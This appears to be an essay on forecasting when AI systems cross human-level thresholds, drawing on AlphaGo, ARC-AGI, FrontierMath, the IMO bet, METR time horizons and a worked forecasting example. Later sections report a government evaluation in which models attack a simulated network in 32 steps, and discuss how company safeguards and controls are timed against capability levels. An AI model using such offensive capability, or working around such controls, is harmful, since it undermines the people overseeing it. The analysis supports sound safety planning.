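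Brundage also adjusted for data and staffing. AlphaGo had learned from a large set of human games, and he didn't know whether its competitors had used anything similar. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two working on its Go program. The competitors were also improving quickly. Facebook's program had gained two or three amateur ranks in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached a high amateur rank in January 2016, reportedly after its programmer added neural networks.

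The hardware adjustment is persuasive but may go too far. It assumes that any Go program could have used extra computing power equally well. Brundage acknowledges that nobody had run Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster like DeepMind's, and an older program might have gained much less from it. If so, AlphaGo's ability to play better with more processors was part of the advance. He also points out that AlphaGo's networks could beat every existing program without any search, which more hardware for searching cannot explain. The adjustment for data is now less persuasive, because AlphaGo Zero later surpassed every earlier version without training on any human games.

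Brundage suggested that humans occupy a fairly narrow band of the possible skill levels, since better hardware alone could move a program through much of that band. He also cited Atari video games, where programs were near the human level only briefly, around 2014 and 2015, before their average score reached about six times the human score.

The 49 years in chess are consistent with a narrow band, because a band can be narrow in terms of computing power and still take decades to cross. If the computing power available for a fixed price doubles every two years, a hundredfold increase takes about 13 years. A wealthy company can buy the same increase immediately. The speed of a crossing then depends on when someone decides to pay for it, and performance on a task that nobody has spent much on can improve very quickly.

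### Yudkowsky and Christiano on what AlphaGo shows

AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagree about what AlphaGo implies for more general AI. Yudkowsky has long argued that AI could become far more capable abruptly, while Christiano expects its capabilities to grow more continuously.

Yudkowsky argues, in a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, that a program with 19 of its successor's 20 main ideas need not have 95% of its successor's ability. In his view, AlphaGo added very little to existing AI technology "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". People can list its technical precursors, he says, but these "wouldn't be smooth precursors on a graph of Go-playing ability". A forecaster who sees research advancing in small steps should therefore not assume that ability will also improve in small steps.

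Christiano puts more weight on new investment in a neglected problem. Few people had worked on computer Go and there was little money in it, so a strong team with a large budget could quickly make gains that were already within reach. On this view, AlphaGo is weak evidence about fields where many companies spend heavily and compete for every improvement, because somebody has usually made the easy gains already.

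Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that Go programs improved unusually fast and that DeepMind spent far more than its predecessors. They disagree about whether the same thing would have happened in a field that was already crowded. Yudkowsky thinks one more idea can produce a leap even there, while Christiano expects leaps that large to be rare once spending on a task is high.

One question on Issawiki is what AlphaGo's development looked like inside DeepMind, including how many designs the team tried and how good the second-best one was. A dated list of internal versions, with ratings measured on identical hardware, would help a great deal. A gain of several hundred points when the team first added a value network would support Yudkowsky. Dozens of versions that each gained a little would fit Christiano's account better, even if outsiders saw only the last one.

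AlphaGo gained about 600 Elo points in the five months between playing Fan and playing Lee. At their average pace, chess programs would have taken about 14 years to gain as much. DeepMind's investment was already large during those months, so the arrival of a big team can't fully explain the speed. But the team may still have been catching up with what its budget allowed, and nobody outside DeepMind knows how many steps the gain took.

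Experiments could settle more of this than further argument about AlphaGo. One experiment would run the best Go programs of 2014 on AlphaGo's hardware to see how much of the gap remained. A broader test would check, across many tasks, whether large jumps in record performance mostly occur where people had previously spent little. AI Impacts' two AI cases can't be used for this test because neither includes spending data.

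Even a clear answer about Go might not apply to AI in general. According to Issawiki, the economist Robin Hanson sees Go as a narrow technology, unlike a city or a country, which has to do many different things well. One improvement can transform a program that does a single task, but a system that does thousands of tasks needs thousands of improvements, and progress averaged across those tasks tends to be smoother. This objection is weaker for language models, since one better model can improve at many tasks at once.

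### ARC-AGI and FrontierMath

Recent language models have gone from failing certain tests to mastering them in about a year or less. In ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small interactive environments whose rules the solver must discover by acting. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a set of research-level mathematics problems.

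| Test | Earlier score | Later score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0%, May 2025 | 84.6%, February 2026 | 9 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | 6 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |

The human average on ARC-AGI-2 is 60%, so models overtook the average person within those nine months. People can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, also recorded a score of 30.2% on it in July. The rise therefore came in at least two large steps, made by models from different companies.

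The September score also depended on the software around the model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% on the same day with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. Only the first number can be compared with scores from other companies' models.

The FrontierMath scores come from two versions of the test. Epoch AI, which runs it, published a corrected set in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The correction reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Some of the early failures may have been correct answers that the old key rejected, as happened with ImageNet. But those errors cannot explain a score as low as 5%, so most of the gain must be real.

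These tests probably cover a much narrower range of difficulty than chess does. If each problem were like a chess opponent of the same fixed strength, a model that improved from 400 Elo points below the problems to 400 above them would go from solving 9% of them to solving 91%. In chess, those 800 points are less than two-fifths of the gap between a beginner and Rybka. Test percentages and game ratings are not really the same kind of measurement, but the comparison shows how a model can go from failing nearly every problem to solving nearly all of them while its ability crosses only part of the human range.

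Test designers also choose problems that current models fail, because a test that models already pass is of little use. The record therefore begins just before models start to succeed and leaves out the earlier years of progress. A chess test made up only of positions that every program got wrong in 1995 would have produced a similarly steep curve, even though the Swedish ratings were rising steadily.

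Narrow tests probably don't explain all of the speedup, because the programs have changed too. Chess programs took 49 years of work on a single game, whereas general-purpose models have improved on visual puzzles and research mathematics in the same two years. To measure how much faster crossings have become, researchers would need to test old and new models on the same problems, using a scale that runs from beginners to the best experts.

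## Forecasts made before the threshold was crossed

People often call a machine's success sudden because experts had not expected it. The best evidence of what experts expected is a prediction, written beforehand, that gives a date or a probability. Such predictions exist for Go, 32 milestones in a 2016 survey, and the International Mathematical Olympiad. Many of them put success too late and several put it too early, for different reasons.

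### Coulom, Bowling and Yamashita on Go

Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), which announced the win over Fan Hui, reported that experts had expected programs to need at least another ten years to beat an elite professional. According to Brundage, Rémi Coulom, the designer of the Go program Crazy Stone, had given such an estimate in Wired magazine. Others expected it sooner. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in Go programs' strength and calculated that they would pass the best humans in four years.

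| Forecaster | Method | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coulom | Judgement | About ten years | Much too late |
| Bowling, 2015 | Judgement | By 2020 at the latest | Correct |
| Yamashita, 2011 | Extending a trend | 2015 | One or two years too early |

Yamashita's forecast was off by one year if AlphaGo overtook people when it beat Lee Sedol in 2016, or by two years if it did so when it beat Ke Jie in 2017, the date Grace uses.

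Yamashita was also lucky, because two errors in his forecast roughly cancelled. His trend was too optimistic. He made the forecast when programs were improving steadily, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, but progress then slowed. Brundage thinks Yamashita would probably have chosen a later date if he had repeated the calculation in early 2015. The forecast also left out the burst of new effort from DeepMind, whose team, hardware and neural networks made up the lost time.

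The record of Go programs' strength also combined gains from better programs with gains from bigger computers. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, includes both programs that ran on two-core laptops in November 2014 and AlphaGo running on a large cluster.

Coulom was probably wrong mostly because he did not foresee the effort and methods that followed. Brundage reports that game-AI experts at a gathering about a year before AlphaGo generally agreed, correctly, that Google or another company could speed up progress in Go if it made a concerted effort.

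Signs that neural networks would help computers play Go also appeared before AlphaGo. In late 2014 Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey trained a network that, without any search, beat the traditional search program GNU Go in 86% of games. The Chess Programming Wiki lists this result next to a headline from that December predicting that neural networks would soon "thrash" the best human players. A later MIT Technology Review article, *How Facebook's AI researchers built a game-changing Go engine*, suggested that people might soon lose their lead.

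It was less clear which method would work. Feng-hsiung Hsu, a key designer of Deep Blue, proposed using brute-force analysis to master Go, as he had for chess, according to Reliable Plant's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game*. Google wrote in 2016 that traditional brute force had no chance at Go.

Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to ask experts for their forecasts, so nobody can now say what most of them thought. The claim that AlphaGo surprised the experts therefore rests on the forecasts of a few individuals, and a reporter who wants to convey surprise will naturally quote the pessimists.

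Brundage made his own forecast the day before the match with Lee. He took DeepMind's ratings of AlphaGo on different hardware, measured at two seconds per move, and extrapolated them to the equivalent of about five minutes per move. This gave a rating of around 3500, roughly Lee's level. Because DeepMind had also spent months improving the program, he gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning, and it won. Brundage was forecasting only a day ahead, but he extrapolated from measurements of AlphaGo itself, whereas Yamashita had to extrapolate from the record of other people's programs.

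### What researchers expected in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) avoids the problem of hand-picked experts by surveying researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In May and June 2016, 352 researchers responded, 21% of those invited. They estimated when AI could reach 32 milestones, with at least 24 people answering about each one. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50% as the forecast.

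Levermore checked the milestones in February 2023, in a review of the survey's forecasts (Levermore, 2023). The table gives some of the results, with the survey's medians converted to dates:

| Milestone | Median forecast | Met by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of *Angry Birds* | Mid-2019 | No |
| Win the World Series of Poker | Start of 2020 | Yes |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | Start of 2022 | No |
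| Beat the best StarCraft II players | Mid-2022 | No |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | Early 2024 | Yes |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | Mid-2024 | Yes |
| Explain its own moves in games | Mid-2026 | Yes |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | No |

Levermore judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, and estimated that the researchers' answers implied about 9. His own 90% range for the true number was 7 to 15, because some of the judgements were close. The researchers' probabilities were also sensible when grouped:

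| Researchers' stated chance by then | Milestones | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

Levermore calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the forecasts. For yes-or-no questions, this score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, so lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The score got worse when he lengthened or shortened all the predicted timelines by a factor of 1.5, so the researchers had the overall pace about right.

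The researchers were less accurate at predicting which milestones would come first. Giving all 32 milestones the same 28% chance (9 out of 32) would have scored about 0.22, almost as good as the researchers' score. Levermore's method is slightly unfair to them because it rounds most of their probabilities down. But he also found a clear pattern in their errors, with AI progressing faster than they expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

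The errors about text and code came largely from a change of method after the survey, when large language models made rapid progress possible. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) lists BERT in 2018, GPT-3 in 2020 and Gopher in 2021, whose effects could not have appeared in a trend that ended in 2016.

The forecasts for *Angry Birds*, laundry and StarCraft were too early, but the reasons are less clear. The survey asked when a milestone would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to, so if no laboratory tried, we can't tell whether the milestone was feasible. AlphaStar got close to the StarCraft milestone but did not beat the very best players. *Angry Birds* had an annual AI contest but little commercial value, so it may have attracted too little effort. For laundry, researchers may have underestimated how hard it is to handle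 soft objects in the real world.

There are similar doubts about milestones that AI may have met without anyone noticing. *Forecasting AI Progress* says that by 2022 language models could perhaps write a good school history essay or answer easily searchable questions better than an expert, but its authors knew of nobody who had tested recent models on those exact tasks.

Forecasts also change with the wording of the question. When the survey's respondents estimated the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of producing a top-forty song, their median answer was ten years away. When they estimated the chance of this happening within ten years, the median was 27.5%. A forecaster who quotes one answer should check whether the other supports the same conclusion.

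The forecast for the Putnam contest has the largest error in the table. The model that had solved nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems by September 2026 can very probably match the best students at the Putnam, more than 23 years earlier than the researchers' median forecast.

### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky, who disagree about what AlphaGo implies, also made forecasts about mathematics. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), each country's best school students try to solve six problems, and about 8% of them win gold medals. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

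In July 2025 an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit of 4.5 hours. It scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold, and the contest's coordinators graded its solutions, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI also claimed 35 points for an experimental model, whose solutions three former medallists had graded. A comment under Christiano's post says that a prediction market on the question resolved "yes" with his confirmation.

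Yudkowsky came closer, but both men had thought a gold medal unlikely. On this one question, Christiano's Brier score is 0.85 and Yudkowsky's is 0.71 if his forecast is taken as 16%. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. One bet of this kind cannot settle a disagreement about how AI develops, but it does measure the two men's relative accuracy. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability, so someone who began by trusting the two equally should now give him two-thirds of the weight. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have shifted toward Christiano by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1.

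*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) notes that prediction markets had put a low probability on gold that year. The OpenAI researcher who announced the company's result recalled predicting in 2021 that models would score 30% on MATH, an easier set of problems, by July 2025. He had thought everyone else was too optimistic.

Christiano wrote beforehand that the bet would reveal little about extrapolation, because he knew of almost no trend in the area. He also expected it to reveal little about progress in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. With hardly any trend to misread, the forecasts erred mainly about effort and methods. In 2024 Google DeepMind had scored 28 points with specialised systems that took two or three days and needed experts to translate the problems into a formal language. The 2025 model worked in ordinary language, and the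 company had trained it further with reinforcement learning on mathematical problems.

But the gold medal did not require a sudden gain in ability. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) compared the problems using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The models solved the five problems rated 5 to 25 and failed the one rated 50. Two months earlier, Google had announced that its model had solved a problem rated 30 from the American national contest. In 2024, its specialised system had solved one rated 40.

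Epoch AI concluded that the models had mainly become more reliable, because they solved all five problems without a logical gap and with only one submission each. The selection of problems also helped. Only one other contest since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower for difficulty, and a slightly harder second or third problem could have left the models with a silver medal.

Christiano had given a lower chance, 4%, that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests. The models of July 2025 failed that year's hardest problem. He was right for that year that gold would be easier, but he underestimated how likely it was.

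He had also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise to powerful AI, from 30% to perhaps 50%, or by less if the AI failed the hardest problem. Epoch AI's analysis is a reason for an even smaller increase, since the models needed only a modest improvement to reach the gold-medal score.

### Underestimates in a crowded field

Neglect cannot explain more recent forecasting errors about programming, where many companies compete. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel of experts and experienced forecasters it regularly surveys about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026, rising later to 33%. The institute found that benchmark results had outpaced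 most forecasters' near-term expectations.

Progress may be hard to forecast partly because of how it is measured, since scores on a hard test tend to follow an S-shaped curve. A forecaster who sees a rise from 2% to 5% and expects another three points will be too cautious if the curve is about to steepen.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, uses a scale that covers many tasks at once. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then has a model attempt them. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve of the form

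chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same shape as the Elo formula, with the logarithm of the task's length in place of the opponent's rating.

If *b* is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its horizon has to grow sixteenfold, or four doublings, for its success on sixteen-hour tasks to rise from 20% to 80%. Even at the very fast rate of one doubling every four months, that takes sixteen months, so the crossing is gradual on this scale.

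| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The values up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are models from the AI company Anthropic.

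In the January table, the horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole record since 2019, which is 3.6-fold growth a year. Since 2024, it doubled every 89 days, which is 17-fold growth a year. Later estimates of the doubling time by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute are close to four months, or about 8-fold growth a year.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Mythos Preview's "at least 16 hours" is therefore a lower limit, and it doesn't show whether progress sped up or slowed down in 2026. METR also doesn't guarantee that the horizon would be the same for other kinds of work.

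### Thirty-two steps through a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a longer task in which a model attacks a simulated computer network in 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts, and in a later test it did so in 6 of 10.

Someone who counted only complete attacks would have seen nothing until Mythos Preview, although Opus 4.6 had already been getting halfway. If all the steps are equally difficult and independent, and a model succeeds at each with probability *p*, it finishes with probability *p*³²:

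| Success per step | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
| 99% | 72% |

Finishing 3 of 10 attempts thus implies about 96.3% success per step, and 6 of 10 implies about 98.4%. A gain of two percentage points per step doubles the completion rate, as small gains on single photographs did for Asirra. The failure rate per step falls from 3.7% to 1.6%, a substantial improvement but much less startling than going from no complete attacks to six in ten.

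Ten attempts are also too few for precise estimates. With 3 successes, the 95% confidence interval for the true completion rate runs from 7% to 65%. If the rate had not changed between the two tests, the second would still show at least this large an improvement by chance about 18% of the time.

The assumption of equal, independent steps is wrong in several ways, one being that some steps are harder than others. Suppose a model succeeds 99.9% of the time at 31 of the steps and 31% of the time at the remaining one. It finishes 30% of its attempts, and if its success at the hard step doubles to 62%, it finishes 60%. This explanation fits the observed rates as well as equal steps do, but it attributes the whole improvement to the hard step.

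Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. If each attempt ends at the first failed step, that average requires a success rate of about 95.3% per step. A model with that rate at every step would finish about 22% of its attempts and have only a 9% chance of finishing none of ten attempts. Since Opus 4.6 never finished, a few steps late in the attack were probably harder than the rest.

A model that misunderstands the network early on may fail several later steps for the same reason, while information from one step can make the next easier. Models can also often retry a step. If each try has an 80% chance of success, three independent tries give a 99.2% chance of passing, so learning to notice failures can raise the completion rate even if the model gets no better at any single technique. Researchers who want to forecast completions should therefore record the success rate and number of tries at each step,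 instead of inferring them from the overall completion rate.

### A procedure and a worked example

A forecaster can use these cases as follows:

1. Choose a continuous measure that already registers some success. If every model scores zero, easier versions of the task, hints or partial credit may supply one.
2. Locate the threshold on that measure. For the network attack, finishing nine attempts in ten would need about 99.7% success per step, if the steps were equal.
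3. Estimate the rate of progress and how uncertain it is, using more than one period.
4. Allow for a jump from new methods or spending, and make the allowance larger where past effort was small.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes jumps equal to more than about ten years of past progress as rare on measures that people care about. But it deals separately with measures that rise above zero for the first time. A pass-or-fail test that every model fails is one of these, so a forecaster cannot rely on the low rate of jumps for such a test.

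For a worked example, take a forecaster in February 2026 who wants to know when a model will reach a time horizon of 200 hours, or five 40-hour weeks. Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours, so it has to double log₂(200/12) = 4.06 times. The answer depends mainly on the rate:

| Doubling time | Weight | 200 hours without a jump | With a fourfold jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 25% | February 2027 | August 2026 |
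| 4 months | 50% | June 2027 | October 2026 |
| 196 days | 25% | April 2028 | March 2027 |

The forecaster chose the weights by judgement. An error in the starting value affects the forecast much less than an error in the rate. If the true starting horizon were 20% lower, growth to the forecast level would take another third of a doubling, or about six weeks more at the middle rate.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that, during 2026, a new method or a large increase in spending multiplies the horizon by four in one step. Without this jump, none of the three rates reaches 200 hours by the end of 2026. With it, the first two do, so the probability of crossing by then rises from zero to 20% × 75% = 15%. The probability of crossing by the end of 2027 rises only from 75% to 80%.

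METR could not confirm such a crossing with its present tasks, which give reliable measurements only up to 16 hours. Someone would have to build and time much longer tasks before models reach the threshold, and that takes months of human work.

### Company safety thresholds

AI companies face this problem when their own rules tie safeguards to a level of ability. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two such levels, "High" and "Critical". A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

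On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cyber ability, which it did as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, and on 1 September it classified Astra as its first Critical model. This was about seven months after the first High classification and less than four weeks after the public warning.

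Those seven months are only a rough measure of progress. OpenAI describes the levels in words and assigns them by judgement, and it may have applied the precautionary High label in February before GPT-5.3-Codex reached that level. Companies also test individual models rather than tracking ability continuously, so an ability can cross a threshold between two tests. If the ability doubles every four months, a model tested three months after the last one will be about 1.7 times as capable on that scale.

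Waiting for a model to reach the threshold therefore leaves too little time to build safeguards. The worked example suggests how much earlier a company should start. If new safeguards take six months to build and the relevant measure doubles every four months, work has to begin when models are at about a third of the threshold. If the measure doubles every 89 days, work has to begin at about a quarter. To be ready even if a fourfold jump comes on top of the four-month trend during those six months, a company would have to begin at about one-eleventh of the threshold. If no jump comes, the safeguards will be ready about eight months early.
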